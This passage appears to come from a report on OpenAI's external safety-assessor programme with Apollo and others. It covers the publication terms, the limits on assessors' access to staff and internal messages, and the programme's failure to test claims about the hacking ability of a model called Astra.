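Apollo's terms with OpenAI leave it fairly free to publish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

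The assessors' access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such programmes exist yet. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of all four assessors but concluded, correctly on the published terms, that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

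OpenAI's assessors will mostly examine how its models behave and whether its safeguards work. Their reports could expose false reassurance about either. But none of the four tasks is to check whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, the claim behind its Critical rating, so the programme could miss an exaggeration of Astra's hacking ability.
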